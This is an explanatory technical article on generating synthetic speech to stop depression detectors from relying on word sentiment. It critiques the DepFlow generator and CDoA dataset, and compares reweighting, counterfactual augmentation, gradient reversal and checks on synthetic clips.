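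Adding only benign speech can make the words independent of the diagnosis if the classes get different amounts. Adding 1,500 benign clips to the depressed class and none to the healthy class gives the depressed class 400 negative and 1,600 benign clips, while the healthy class has 100 negative and 400 benign. Depressed speakers then account for four fifths of both the negative and the benign clips. But this requires many synthetic clips and creates a four-to-one imbalance between the classes, which the developer must then correct, for example by giving each healthy clip four times the weight.

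### What Li and colleagues generated

Li and colleagues built their augmented training set, CDoA, from a bank of sentences. They took the transcripts of the DAIC-WOZ training interviews, which DeepSeek R1 had sorted by sentiment, and put the positive and neutral utterances in a benign bank and the negative ones in a "depressive" bank. DepFlow then spoke sentences in the participants' voices, with a level of depression set by each participant's own PHQ-8 score. The number of synthetic utterances per participant depended on severity:

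| Severity | Class | Synthetic utterances per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | healthy | 13 |
| Mild | healthy | 34 |
| Moderate | depressed | 2 |
| Moderately severe | depressed | 91 |
| Severe | depressed | 194 |

With the real utterances included, the set has 5,760 utterances, 2,880 in each class.

Li and colleagues write that having two banks allows "explicit control over semantic polarity", but they don't describe using the negative one. They mention only benign text when describing the generation step, and their introduction says that healthy speakers received "predominantly positive content". So CDoA, as described, follows the benign-only plan. Its synthetic speech lacks healthy voices with gloomy words, the combination that would teach a detector that negative words don't imply depression.

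The practical effect is small because the correlation was weak to begin with. If half of each class is synthetic and all the synthetic speech is benign, the negative share falls from 36.2% to 18.1% among depressed speakers and from 30.2% to 15.1% among healthy ones. Depressed speakers' utterances are still 1.2 times as likely to be negative as healthy speakers' are. For benign utterances, the ratio moves from 0.91 to 0.96, closer to the neutral value of 1. In a corpus with a four-to-one correlation, the same recipe would leave a serious shortcut.

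For every 1,000 real utterances in each class, making sentiment independent of depression would require only 60 new depressed-benign utterances and 60 new healthy-negative ones. CDoA seems to contain far more synthetic speech than that. Li and colleagues don't report the total, but the quotas for depressed participants fit a plan to equalize the severity levels. If the training set had 20 moderate, 7 moderately severe and 4 severe participants, and each contributed 46 real utterances, each level would have about 960 real and synthetic utterances combined, a third of the 2,880. About half of the depressed utterances would then be synthetic. This reconstruction from the published quotas could be wrong, but it suggests that most of the synthetic speech served to balance classes and severity levels, not to break the link between depression and sentiment.

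The sentiment counts also raise doubt about whether a generator was needed to break the link. Li and colleagues had 9,234 real training utterances, but their final training set had only 5,760, including synthetic ones, so they must have left out at least 3,400 real ones. The full set contains roughly 1,800 benign utterances from depressed participants and 1,900 negative ones from healthy participants. Selecting real utterances by sentiment could have made the words independent of the diagnosis. Synthesis is easier to justify where real speech is scarce, as it is for severe depression.

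The quotas also determine whose voices a detector is trained on. On the same reconstruction, the four severely depressed participants supply 776 of about 1,450 synthetic depressed utterances, while the 20 moderately depressed participants supply 40. The method is arguably meant for moderately depressed people who hide it well, but the synthetic data barely represents them.

The quotas also risk creating another shortcut. Only seven participants in the whole corpus have severe depression, and six are women. If four of the seven are in the training set, at least three are women, with 194 synthetic utterances each. Women in DAIC-WOZ were already more likely than men to be depressed, and the quotas may well make a female voice a stronger cue for depression.

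Schrouff and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to show that balancing the data on one cue can be insufficient when a second cue is also correlated with the answer. A network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or larger than five, and the colour of some added noise was correlated with the answer. Balancing the data on colour raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. When the position of a small cross was also correlated with the answer, worst-group accuracy after balancing only on colour was 56%.

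### Why not simply reweight?

A developer can reach independence without generating anything, for example by discarding examples until every cell is as small as the smallest. This leaves 400 of the 1,000 clips in the four-cell example, and would leave 224 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that very few examples may remain when data are scarce and the correlation is strong.

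The other way is to keep every clip and multiply its loss by P(y)P(c) / P(y,c). In the four-cell example, each of the 800 congruent clips gets a weight of 0.625 and each of the 200 conflict clips gets a weight of 2.5.

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) compares reweighting and generation theoretically. Its main example is hospital notes, where the label is the patient's condition and the cue is the caregiver's writing style. The style helps predict the condition because certain caregivers see certain patients. *Counterfactual augmentation* rewrites each note as each of the other caregivers would have written it and keeps the label.

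In the four-cell example, this would give each of the 1,000 clips a twin with the same voice and the opposite kind of words, making 500 clips in each cell. This requires 1,000 synthetic clips, compared with 600 for filling the rare cells, but every voice then occurs with both kinds of words, so the speakers in the negative and benign clips don't differ in any other way.

Their first result shows why the cue should be independent of the label in the training data. They assume that the correlation between label and cue may change arbitrarily after training, while the rest of the process that produces the data stays the same. They also assume that some part of the input is unaffected by the cue and contains all the input's information about the label beyond what the cue provides. For depression, this part would be the voice. Under these assumptions, the best classifier for data in which the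 cue is uniform and independent of the label uses only that part. Its accuracy is the same under every correlation, and no other classifier has better worst-case accuracy.

The second result is about how much data each method needs. With unlimited data, reweighting finds the same classifier. With limited data, a few heavily weighted examples make the estimated loss noisy, and the bound on the error grows with the average squared weight. That average is 1.56 in the four-cell example, so 1,000 weighted clips are worth about 640 unweighted ones. In a set with 95 congruent examples for every 5 conflict ones it is 5.3, and 1,000 clips are worth only about 190. (Feder and colleagues' formula has the two distributions the other way round, which would cap the figure at 2 in these examples. The numbers here use the standard form for importance weights.)

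Perfect counterfactuals avoid this penalty because their bound shrinks with the square root of N, the number of original examples, however strong the correlation. Counterfactuals add knowledge of how the input changes when only the cue changes. Rewriting examples does not increase N, though, and Feder and colleagues warn against treating counterfactuals as more data in the ordinary sense. For example, a hundred cheerful sentences in one depressed participant's voice are still evidence about only one depressed person.

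For imperfect counterfactuals, the bound also includes the average distance between the generated examples and the true counterfactuals, and the extra error of the best classifier for the generated data. Neither term shrinks as N grows. All of the bounds here are upper bounds, so comparing them suggests which method will do better but doesn't prove it.

### The 2023 simulation

Feder and colleagues tested the effect of imperfect counterfactuals on artificial data, where they could compute the true ones. Each example had ten numbers that depended on the label and 300 that depended on a cue with eight possible values. They made counterfactuals by shifting the 300 numbers from the average for one cue value to the average for another, and corrupted them by making only part of that shift. In the most heavily corrupted version they report, the average shift was 20% of the correct distance.

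They trained on 600 examples and varied the strength of the correlation, measured as mutual information, which is the number of bits the cue provides about the label. One bit would determine the label completely. Corruption did more damage as the correlation strengthened. This makes sense because a partial shift leaves some of the original cue in every copy, and that remainder helps predict the label only if the original cue did. Augmentation with the 20% shift still did better than the baselines under strong correlation.

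A second experiment held the correlation at about 0.74 bits, roughly equivalent to a two-valued cue agreeing with the label 96% of the time, and increased the number of training examples. Accuracy levelled off with the corrupted augmentation but kept improving with reweighting, which eventually overtook augmentation with a 20% shift. The best accuracy here was 84.9%, from augmentation with a 30% shift and 1,999 examples. A classifier given only the ten useful numbers reached 93.4%.

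The choice depends on the quality of the generator, the strength of the correlation and the amount of real data. A mediocre generator is most useful when real examples are few, and reweighting becomes more attractive as their number grows. Depression corpora are small, which favours generation. But sentiment in DAIC-WOZ provides only about 0.003 bits of information about the diagnosis, compared with 0.28 bits in the four-cell example. With a correlation that weak, all of these methods would probably perform similarly.

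In the same paper, Feder and colleagues used a real generator, GPT-4, on restaurant reviews. They selected training reviews so that mentioning the food was correlated with a good or bad rating, then tested on data where the correlation had changed. Accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with reweighting and 75% when GPT-4 had rewritten reviews to change whether they mentioned the food. When GPT-4 instead rewrote each review in the style of another chosen at random, accuracy was 62%. This supports choosing the combinations deliberately, though the targeted set had 2,537 rewritten reviews and the random one had 1,000, so quantity may explain part of the gap.

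### Later results on imperfect generators

Later theoretical work also found that more real data can't make up for a biased generator. *Theoretical Foundations of Synthetic Oversampling and Augmentation* (Nakada, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rule that fills every cell up to the size of the largest, as in the plan that adds 300 clips to each rare cell. One part of the excess error shrinks as the largest cell grows. The other part depends on the generator's bias and shrinks only if the generator improves. This second part weights the bias in each cell by the share of the cell that is synthetic, which is 75% for both rare cells in the example.

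This is a reason to generate no more than independence requires. In the four-cell example, filling every cell to the same size is an efficient way to reach independence, but in DAIC-WOZ it wouldn't be. Benign speech there is about twice as common as negative speech in both classes, so with 1,000 real utterances per class, equal cells would take 792 synthetic utterances, while independence would take 120.

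Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, studied a program that edits text and sometimes changes the wrong part. In their example, the label is a beer's rating for smell, and the correlated cue is what the review says about taste. The program should flip the label and rewrite the sentence about smell. If it rewrites the sentence about taste instead, a positive review becomes one with a negative label, a great smell and a terrible taste, which strengthens the correlation between taste and the label. In their simplified model, the program picks the wrong sentence with probability α and writes about the wrong subject with probability α. The wanted signal then keeps a fraction 1 − α of its association with the label, and the unwanted one keeps a fraction α.

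Some errors do less harm. If the program replaces the taste sentence with "It smells terrible", the review contradicts itself but doesn't reinforce the link with taste. Plyler and Chi also found that repeating the process can reduce errors. They trained a new model on the augmented data, used it to choose the next round of edits, and did better than the baselines on all eight of their text datasets. In their theory, however, if the first model's error rate is above a threshold, each round makes the edits worse, until the process settles on the wrong signal.

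For speech, the most worrying error is a voice that changes along with the words. If one in three synthetic clips fails this way under the plan that adds 300 clips to each rare cell, 100 clips labelled depressed will have a healthy-sounding voice and benign words, and 100 labelled healthy will have a depressed-sounding voice and negative words. A table of clips by label and words would still show 400 in every cell, so it would not reveal the error.

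A detector that also receives the voice can be more accurate if it uses the words. If all the real clips sound the way their labels suggest, 500 clips combine a depressed-sounding voice with negative words, and 400 of them are labelled depressed. Another 300 combine a depressed-sounding voice with benign words, and all of them are labelled depressed. The detector would learn the reverse of the original shortcut, treating a depressed-sounding speaker as more likely to be depressed when the words are benign.

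A cue can be independent of the label overall and still be informative once the model knows the rest of the input. Schrouff and colleagues created an extreme case with their digits by making the colour of the noise depend on both the label and the cue. They balanced the data as before, and worst-group accuracy was zero. A developer who balances the cells therefore also has to check how many of the synthetic voices match their labels, because the cell counts don't measure this.

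## Building a generator that changes the voice and keeps the words

To produce conflict examples for depression, a generator has to make a voice sound depressed whatever words it speaks. Li and colleagues built DepFlow to do this in three stages. An encoder turns a recording into 32 numbers that describe how depressed the voice sounds. A text-to-speech system takes those numbers as input, along with the words and the speaker's identity. For new speech, a severity control computes the 32 numbers from a PHQ-8 score instead of a recording.

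### Summarising how depressed a voice sounds

The encoder starts from WavLM-Large, a network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. WavLM turns a recording into a sequence of feature vectors, one for each short slice of time, or frame. A small layer converts each vector to 256 numbers. Attention pooling then gives each frame a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and computes the weighted mean and standard deviation of each of the 256 numbers across the frames. Frames that are informative about depression can therefore count for more than frames of background noise, and the standard deviation measures how much the voice varies. Further layers compress these statistics to the 32 numbers of the *depression embedding*.

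A small network attached to the embedding, called a head, predicts the speaker's severity level. The usual PHQ-8 levels are healthy (0–4), mild (5–9), moderate (10–14), moderately severe (15–19) and severe (20–24). Because they have an order, the head answers four yes-or-no questions: is the severity above healthy, above mild, above moderate, and above moderately severe? For a participant who scored 18, the right answers are yes, yes, yes and no. The loss adds up the log loss on the four answers:

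L_sup = −Σ [t_k log σ(o_k) + (1 − t_k) log(1 − σ(o_k))]

Here t_k is 1 if the correct answer to question k is yes and 0 if it is no, and σ(o_k) is the probability the head assigns to yes. If the head classifies a severely depressed speaker as healthy, it gets all four questions wrong, but if it classifies the same speaker as moderately severe, it gets only one wrong. An ordinary five-way classifier would treat those two mistakes alike.

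Every utterance inherits its speaker's score, even if it doesn't sound depressed. The encoder could also learn shortcuts. The training set has only 107 people, each with a single score, so the encoder could learn to recognise each person and associate them with their score. It could also use the words, since WavLM's features contain information about them.

### How gradient reversal removes information

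Li and colleagues try to block both shortcuts with gradient reversal. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes this technique as a way to make a network's features from two datasets hard to tell apart. The same method can target any attribute the developer has labels for, such as who is speaking.

The developer attaches a classifier that tries to identify the speaker from the embedding. Training normally adjusts every weight in whatever direction lowers the loss, and the gradient supplies that direction. A gradient reversal layer sits between the embedding and the classifier. On the way forward it passes the embedding through unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −1. The classifier's weights therefore change so as to identify speakers better, while the encoder's weights change so as to make them harder to identify. The encoder's update is:

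θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ)

θ stands for the encoder's weights, μ for the learning rate, L_y for the loss on the main task, L_d for the loss of the classifier that looks for the unwanted attribute, and λ for the strength of the reversal. Without the reversal, the minus sign before λ would be a plus.

Suppose one number in the embedding, z, is +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, and the speaker classifier gives Anna a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). The classifier then assigns 73% to the right speaker in both cases. An ordinary update would raise Anna's number and lower Ben's, making the two easier to distinguish. The reversed gradient lowers Anna's and raises Ben's, and if nothing opposes it, the numbers move together until the classifier does no better than chance. If z also helps to predict severity, the severity loss may push the two values apart, and the result depends on the weights of the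 two losses.

DepFlow's encoder has four losses:

L_total = 1.0 L_sup + 0.2 L_id + 0.2 L_adv-spk + 0.1 L_adv-con

L_id is the speaker classifier's ordinary loss, L_adv-spk is the loss of the same classifier behind a reversal layer, and L_adv-con does the equivalent for phonetic content. The two speaker terms could cause a problem in a reimplementation because they have equal weights and share a classifier. If both gradients reached the encoder, they would cancel out and nothing would remove the speaker's identity. The obvious fix is to stop the gradient of L_id before it reaches the encoder, so that this term trains only the classifier. Li and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

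The content classifier is trained to predict a weak target. HuBERT assigns each frame to a unit that roughly corresponds to a speech sound, and the most common unit becomes the label for the whole utterance. "I had a lovely weekend" and "I had a lousy weekend" could easily share a label, so an embedding could keep the classifier from predicting the label and still reveal the sentiment of the words. Li and colleagues already had a sentiment label for each utterance in their analysis. Training the classifier to predict sentiment would have been more direct, because sentiment is the cue they want the detector to ignore.

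Even with a good target, gradient reversal may leave information behind. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the opposing classifier ended training at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, but a new classifier trained on the finished representation recovered the attribute substantially more often. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result, which it says is more likely when the opposing classifier has too little capacity or the unwanted attribute is correlated with the target.

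In DAIC-WOZ, each person has one severity score, so any information about severity is also information about the speaker. An embedding that revealed the exact severity, for example, would narrow the speaker down to the few people with that score. The encoder can at best discard whatever distinguishes people with the same severity, so a high error rate for the speaker classifier is desirable only up to a point.

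### Turning text and noise into speech

DepFlow adapts the text-to-speech system introduced in *Matcha-TTS* (Mehta, Tu and colleagues, 2023). Matcha-TTS converts text into phonemes, the individual speech sounds, and a text encoder turns each phoneme into a vector. A duration predictor estimates how many frames each phoneme should last, and the system repeats the phoneme's vector that many times. A decoder then produces a mel-spectrogram, which shows how much energy the speech has in each frequency band over time. A separate network called a vocoder converts the spectrogram into audio.

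The decoder learns by flow matching. Training pairs each real spectrogram x₁ with random noise x₀ of the same size and draws a nearly straight path between them. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the point on the path is

x_t = (1 − (1 − σ)t) x₀ + t x₁

and the velocity that the decoder has to predict is

u = x₁ − (1 − σ) x₀

σ is a small constant, 0.0001 in Mehta and colleagues' experiments. Suppose one value in the spectrogram is 3 and the noise at that position is −1. The target velocity is then 3.9999, or about 4. Halfway along the path, the value is about 1. The decoder receives this halfway value, the time and the encoded text, and the training loss is the squared difference between its prediction and 4.

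To generate speech, the system starts from fresh noise and moves it in steps, following the velocity that the decoder predicts. The velocity is constant for any one training pair, so the steps can be large. Mehta and colleagues ran a listening test with a single-speaker version of the system. Listeners rated its naturalness 3.84 out of 5 with ten steps and 3.65 with two, compared with 4.13 for real recordings passed through the vocoder.

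Li and colleagues first trained this system on VCTK, a corpus of 110 English speakers, without any information about depression. They then fine-tuned the whole system on the training and development interviews of DAIC-WOZ, adding the depression embedding as an input. The loss has three parts, for the phoneme durations, the text encoder's rough prediction of the spectrogram, and the decoder's velocities. All three measure how well the system reproduces real recordings, so the loss doesn't test whether the voice still sounds depressed when the words are cheerful.

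The words can still affect the voice, because they reach the decoder through the text encoder, while the two adversarial classifiers act on the depression embedding. If people in the recordings sound brighter when they say cheerful things, the text encoder can learn that pattern, however well the embedding separates depression from words. The weak correlation between sentiment and diagnosis in DAIC-WOZ doesn't prevent this, because the words and tone of a single utterance may be much more strongly linked.

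### Why scale and shift the channels?

DepFlow feeds the depression embedding into the decoder with a technique called FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, developed it for answering questions about images. A layer of the decoder has many channels, each a feature that varies over time. A small network converts the 32 numbers of the embedding into a scale γ and a shift β for each channel, and the decoder replaces the channel's values h with

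h′ = γh + β

Suppose a channel tracks loudness and has the values 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6 over three frames. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, FiLM changes them to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. This halves the difference between the loudest and quietest frames, as one would want for a flatter voice. A shift alone would move all three values by the same amount and leave the difference unchanged. The same γ and β apply to every frame, so FiLM suits a property that lasts for the whole utterance but can't directly make one word sound more depressed than the next.

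A simpler option is concatenation, which appends the embedding to a layer's input. Perez and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to shifting without scaling. Li and colleagues rejected it because they considered the conditioning weak and often unable to influence the deeper layers. They also rejected cross-attention, in which the decoder would learn what to take from the embedding at each point, because they thought it required more computation than necessary.

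The evidence for FiLM over concatenation comes mostly from images. Perez and colleagues' network answered 97.4% of validation questions correctly when trained with both scale and shift, 96.9% with the scale alone and 95.9% with the shift alone, so the shift alone did nearly as well. Accuracy was still 97.3% with FiLM in only the first of four blocks, which casts some doubt on the idea that the conditioning must enter at every depth. Li and colleagues reasonably chose FiLM for DepFlow, but they report no version with concatenation, so we can't tell from their results how much FiLM helped.

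Speaking rate is a bigger concern, because slower speech and longer pauses are among the most common signs of depression in the voice. The duration predictor sets the length of each phoneme before the decoder runs, and Li and colleagues describe FiLM only in the decoder. If the predictor assigns 300 frames to a sentence, the decoder can make some of them quieter, but it can't add more to slow the sentence down. They write that FiLM modulates the "pacing" of the speech, which seems doubtful if it acts only on the decoder. A participant's slow delivery could still come through if the duration predictor receives the speaker's identity, but the severity setting would not control it.

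*Synthesizing the Lombard Effect* (2026) adapts the same Matcha-TTS design to the louder, slower and clearer speech people use in noisy places. That system uses phoneme durations to link the text to the slower delivery. Giving DepFlow's duration predictor the depression embedding would be a small change.

### Turning a questionnaire score into a voice

During fine-tuning, the depression embedding comes from real recordings. For new speech, Li and colleagues want to set the severity with a PHQ-8 score, so they build five *prototypes*, one for each severity level. They average the embeddings of each participant's utterances, then average across the participants at each level and rescale the result to length 1. The corpus has so few severely depressed people that the severe prototype averages a handful of voices at most, and any trait those people share may also appear in the speech generated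 as severe.

A score s first becomes a control value between −1 and 1:

α(s) = (s − 12) / 12

For a score of 18, this is 6/12, or 0.5. DepFlow finds the two neighbouring prototypes and blends them with a weight τ between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues give no formula for τ, and the result depends on where the prototypes sit on the scale. They could be evenly spaced, at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, or each could sit at the middle of its PHQ-8 range, at scores of 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22.

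| PHQ-8 score | Control value | Evenly spaced prototypes | Prototypes at mid-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | healthy | healthy |
| 10 | −0.17 | 33% mild, 67% moderate | 40% mild, 60% moderate |
| 18 | 0.5 | moderately severe | 80% moderately severe, 20% severe |
| 24 | 1 | severe | severe |

The two readings differ only slightly for a score of 18. Under both, a participant who scores 10, just enough to count as depressed, gets a voice that is at least a third "mild", and mild belongs to the healthy class. Conflict examples for such participants will be weak even if the generator works perfectly.

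The blending uses spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. All the prototypes have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere in 32 dimensions. A straight line between two of them cuts through the inside of the sphere, so an ordinary weighted average is shorter than either. SLERP follows the surface instead:

slerp(p, q; τ) = [sin((1 − τ)θ) p + sin(τθ) q] / sin θ

θ is the angle between the prototypes p and q. If it were 60 degrees and τ were 0.2, the weights would be 0.86 and 0.24, and the blend would have length 1. A straight average with weights 0.8 and 0.2 would have length 0.92. The shorter vector might act as a weaker instruction to the decoder, or at least an unfamiliar one. But if the angle were 20 degrees, even the halfway point of the straight line would be only 1.5% too short. Li and colleagues don't report the angles, so SLERP may matter a lot here or hardly at all.

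### Filters, cloned voices and instructions

A developer can avoid training a generator by applying fixed rules to ordinary synthetic speech. In *DepressGEN*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer interview questions in the style of a depressed patient, and a text-to-speech system spoke the answers with frequent pauses. They then flattened the volume by reducing any excess over −20 dB to a third, so a passage at −11 dB dropped to −17 dB. They also removed frequencies above 3,000 Hz to dull the voice and slowed the faster passages.

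These congruent clips pair gloomy words with a gloomy voice, so training on them would strengthen the link between words and diagnosis. But the filters don't depend on the text, so the same recipe would work on cheerful sentences. Another advantage is that the developer knows exactly what changed. However, a detector may learn to recognize the filtering itself. If every clip with nothing above 3,000 Hz is labeled "depressed", the missing frequencies become a new shortcut.

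Liang and colleagues also filtered the clips with a network trained on real recordings, keeping each clip with a probability equal to the network's estimate that the speaker was depressed. The detector's F1 score on audio was 0.66 both without synthetic speech and with unfiltered clips, and 0.69 with filtered clips. For conflict examples, this kind of filter could remove the clips the developer wants most. If the network relied partly on words, it would tend to reject depressed voices speaking cheerful sentences.

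Voice cloning is almost as easy. A system such as CosyVoice 2, which Li and colleagues used as a baseline, copies a voice from a recording and reads any text aloud in that voice. It needs no depression labels, but it has no model of depression, so it may copy a patient's flat delivery as part of the voice or lose it. Li and colleagues see the lack of a depression model as the crucial difference from DepFlow. Its importance is less clear-cut for CDoA, where every participant keeps their own severity. The generator never has to make a healthy person sound depressed, and a faithful clone of a depressed participant would already have the right voice.

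Some systems also accept instructions, such as a request for a sad, tired voice. The result is likely to resemble acted sadness, which may differ from how depressed people speak. *FlexiVoice* (2026) reports that its system followed emotional instructions well when the reference voice was neutral, but less well when the voice or the text expressed a conflicting emotion. To address this, the system was trained on such conflicts and rewarded when an emotion recogniser detected the requested emotion and when the speaker remained recognisable.

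Unlike DepFlow's losses, this directly rewards a voice that conveys the intended emotion when the words suggest a different one. It is only as reliable as the emotion recogniser, which was a version of Emotion2Vec. A classifier built on Emotion2Vec did poorly in the conflict benchmark by Peng and colleagues, so a developer should test the recogniser on clips whose voice and words conflict before using it as a reward.

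Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by steering, which means adding a vector for the wanted emotion to the network's internal activations. They worked with hybrid systems, in which a language module plans the speech and a flow-matching module turns the plan into sound. They found that emotional prosody comes mainly from the language module, so the vector has to go there. DepFlow has no language module, but it has a similar problem because its duration predictor fixes part of the delivery before the flow-matching decoder starts.

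### Changing features instead of sound

Zuo and Mak (2025), in *Counterfactual Augmentation for Speech-based Depression Detection under Data Scarcity*, create new examples inside the detector rather than generating audio. The detector's encoder reduces a clip to 48 numbers, arranged in eight groups of six. The detector then replaces each group with one of 32 learned patterns from that group's codebook, a step called vector quantisation. The eight codebooks allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. Another network, the counterfactual layer, converts a clip's combination into one that should have the opposite label.

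The classifier trains on both versions. The training loss adds the loss on the original features with the true label to the loss on the altered features with the opposite label. A third term penalises a large gap between these two losses, because the classifier could otherwise memorise the originals and do poorly on the altered versions.

This takes few resources and leaves no synthesis artefacts for a detector to pick up. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, macro-F1 averaged 0.630 over five runs, compared with 0.541 for the same detector without the counterfactuals. The standard deviations were 0.06 to 0.07, so the gain is encouraging but not precisely measured. The features also separated speakers less than the baseline's did, which suggests the detector relied less on recognising people.

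The method doesn't hold the words fixed, which is a serious gap if the goal is to break the link between voice and words. The layer only has to produce features that the classifier will give the opposite label, and it may change any of the eight groups. If some of these groups encode sentiment and the classifier uses it, the layer can easily flip the label by changing the sentiment. A depressed voice with gloomy words would then become a healthy voice with cheerful words, which is another congruent example. Plyler and Chi's text-editing program could fail in the same way.

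Zuo and Mak acknowledge that their method uses no causal knowledge and isn't guaranteed to reduce bias, and they suggest that controlling a known confounder directly may be more robust. Feature vectors are also hard to check, because a developer can ask listeners whether the voice in a synthetic clip sounds depressed but can't do the same with a list of 48 numbers.

### A causal model of prosody

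In most of these systems, the network learns how an emotion should change the sound. In *Causal Prosody Mediation for Text-to-Speech*, Suvendu Mohanty instead specifies the causal path in advance with a graph. Text, speaker and emotion all influence prosody (duration, pitch and energy), and prosody, text and speaker then determine the sound. Emotion affects the sound only through prosody, so changing the emotion should not change the sound if the text, speaker and prosody stay the same.

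Two extra losses enforce this during training. The first compares two versions of a sentence, generated with identical prosody but with different emotions given to the decoder, and penalises any difference between them. The second is used when the emotion and the prosody can both change. It penalises changes to the spoken content and rewards the system if a classifier recognises the new emotion.

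Mohanty trained the system on neutral speech and then on about 7,000 utterances by four actors in five styles, such as angry and sleepy. A separate emotion classifier recognised the intended emotion in 94% of the output, compared with 80% for a similar system without the two losses. Removing only the first loss reduced accuracy to about 88%, and removing only the second reduced it to about 75%.

The description of the first loss is puzzling because the loss requires the decoder to receive an emotion, yet the paper also says that the final design keeps emotion out of the decoder. Emotion does enter the text encoder and could reach the decoder from there, but a test that changes only the decoder's emotion input wouldn't detect that. The second loss, which DepFlow lacks, doesn't have this problem. It rewards a recognisable change of voice while the words stay the same.

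Duration, pitch and energy suit depression fairly well, since slow, flat and quiet speech covers most of the common vocal signs. They leave out voice quality, such as breathiness or roughness, as Mohanty acknowledges. A detector trained on the generated speech might learn to ignore voice quality, even where it is informative.

Adapting the method to depression would also be difficult because the second loss needs a classifier that can detect whether a newly generated voice sounds depressed. The equivalent classifier for emotion is easy to train with actors, who can perform the same role in several emotions. In DAIC-WOZ, nobody appears at two levels of severity, and the best available classifier would be a depression detector of the kind the synthetic speech is supposed to improve.

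## Checking the synthetic speech before training on it

When a developer uses a generator to produce a severely depressed voice saying "I had a lovely weekend", the clip enters the training set labelled "depressed" even if the voice doesn't sound depressed. The clip is useful only if it contains those words, sounds like the intended person and sounds depressed. It also should not differ from real recordings in any other way that a detector could use to guess the label. Each of these four properties needs its own check, because a clip can have three of them without the fourth.

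Li and colleagues checked DepFlow on the 47 test participants in DAIC-WOZ. They synthesised 940 utterances at each of the five severity levels, for a total of 4,700 clips.

| Property | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Errors by a speech recogniser | 13.93% (14.06% for real speech) |
| Speaker | Similarity to the real voice, out of 100 | 56.97 |
| Severity | Pairs of clips that the depression encoder ranks in the intended order | 74.4% |
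| Anything else | How easily a classifier can tell real from synthetic speech | not reported |

These figures are averages over cheerful, neutral and gloomy sentences. Separate figures for each kind would have shown whether the severity setting still works when the words are cheerful, as it must in a conflict example.

### Words and speaker

Li and colleagues checked the words by transcribing the clips with Whisper. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct text. For synthetic speech, the rate was between 13.81% and 14.03% at all five severity levels, so a more depressed setting didn't make the words harder to recognise.

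A rate of 14% still means about one error for every seven words, and all errors count equally. If "lovely" comes out as "lousy", that counts no more than a missing "the", but the clip is no longer a conflict example. A developer can catch these errors by running a sentiment classifier on the transcript of each synthetic clip.

The risk varies a lot between generators. Wu and Lee (2026), in *ASR for Affective Speech*, used three emotional TTS systems to read sentences from audiobooks. A recogniser got 1.35% of the words wrong in the original recordings, 3.16% in the CosyVoice2 versions and 10.73% in the EmoVoice versions.

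A matching average error rate also doesn't show that synthetic speech resembles real speech. Tuncer and Türkel (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings to test how well they could replace the originals in estimating a speech recogniser's error rate. Where the synthetic speech was too easy to recognise, adding generic noise corrected the average. But copies in a stock voice were only as useful for the estimate as about nine real recordings, and the best copies were as useful as 70 to 122.

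The speaker check compares a numerical summary of each synthetic voice with that of the matching real utterance. Li and colleagues give 100 as the upper bound, but that is the similarity of a recording to itself. Two other reference points would be more useful: the similarity between two recordings of the same person, and the similarity between recordings of two different people. If these were 60 and 20, a score of 57 would be excellent, but if they were 85 and 50, it would be poor.

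The score falls only from 57.13 at the healthy setting to 56.73 at the severe one, so changing the severity doesn't seem to make the participant sound like a different person. However, the words and the speaker would also stay the same if the severity setting had no effect on the generated speech.

Perfect stability on the speaker measure may not be desirable. Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023) report in *Manifestation of depression in speech* that signs of depression overlap with the characteristics used to recognise a speaker. If so, a voice that really becomes more depressed should also change slightly on the speaker measure.

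### Does the severity setting change the voice?

Li and colleagues ran each synthetic clip through the depression encoder and found the direction in which the embeddings varied most. They used a clip's position along this direction as its measured severity. In 74.4% of pairs with different intended severities, the clip with the higher intended severity also had the higher measured severity (a concordance index of 0.744). Guessing would give 50%. The five versions of an utterance form ten pairs, so on average two or three pairs are in the wrong order. The rank correlation between intended and measured severity was 0.598, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

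They also measured acoustic features directly, without the encoder. For each feature, they computed the rank correlation with intended severity across the five versions:

| Feature | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First formant | 0.635 | 0.800 |
| Second formant | 0.604 | 0.800 |
| Ratio of silence to speech | 0.579 | 0.866 |
| Formant centralisation | −0.489 | −0.600 |
| Shimmer (irregular loudness) | 0.304 | 0.500 |
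| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | −0.259 | −0.500 |
| Jitter (irregular pitch) | −0.068 | −0.100 |
| Average pitch | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| Variation in pitch | 0.058 | 0.100 |

This rank correlation is the best evidence that the severity setting changes the sound. It doesn't show that the changes are audible, because it ignores their size. The correlation would be 1 even if each step in severity raised a formant by only one hertz.

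Li and colleagues interpret the shifts in formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract, as the less precise vowels of depressed speech. The sex imbalance in the corpus could also explain them. Six of the seven severely depressed people are women, whose formants are higher than men's on average, so the severe prototype may push any voice towards female resonances. Average pitch hardly rises, which is evidence against this, although the generator may take pitch mainly from the speaker's identity. Building separate prototypes for men and women would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

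The silence ratio's rank correlation with severity is 0.866 in a typical utterance. Five different values would give a multiple of 0.1, and 0.866 is possible only if the five clips share just two values. The amount of silence therefore seems to jump once between the milder and more severe settings instead of rising gradually. If severity doesn't affect the duration predictor, the extra silence probably comes from quieter frames.

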